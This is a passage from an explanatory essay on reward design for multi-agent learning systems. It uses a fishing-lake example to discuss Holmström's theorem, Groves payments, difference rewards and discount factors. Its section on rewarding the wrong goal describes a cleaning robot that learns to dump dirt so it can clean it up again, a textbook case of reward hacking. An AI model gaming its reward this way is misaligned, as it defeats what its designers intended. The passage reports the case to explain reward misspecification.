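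Holmström's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to teams that can observe only their total output, while the owners can see which boats go out. A contract between programs can work the same way if the system records their actions and transfers the payments automatically.

The contract is harder to set if only the owner knows his loss. An owner who exaggerated, claiming that each new arrival costs him 3, would collect more from the boats that still came but would keep others away, even when they would have raised the total catch. Groves's rule removes the incentive to exaggerate, but its payments generally do not sum to zero, so the owners would still need an outsider to cover the shortfall or take the surplus. The contract also protects only those who sign it, so if the boats' nets ruin the fishing for people on the shore, the owners have no reason to include that loss.

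### A good reward for the wrong goal

Even a perfect difference reward only makes agents pursue G more effectively. Mao and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. If G were the total amount of dirt cleaned, a team of these robots trained with difference rewards would learn to do the same.

The lake has a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose every boat that goes out this season also reduces later catches by 4. The true value of sending out x boats is then x(10 − x) − 4x, or x(6 − x), which peaks at 9 with three boats. If G counts only this season's catch, five boats still go out under the difference reward, for a true value of 5. When each boat earns its own catch, nine go out and the value is −27. The difference reward prevents most of this damage because it subtracts from each boat's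 reward the catch that boat takes from the others, but it doesn't subtract a loss that the designer left out of G.

Giving later rewards more weight would not correct this either. Reinforcement learning programs weight later rewards by a discount factor, like δ in the irrigation example, and Akella set it at 0.99. The designer can raise this number in a moment, whereas Ottoman sultans had to grant life tenure and persuade the holders that they would honour it. But if each season is a separate training run that ends when the boats return to port, the run's rewards never include later seasons' catches, and even a discount factor of 1 would not teach the programs to leave fish in the lake.
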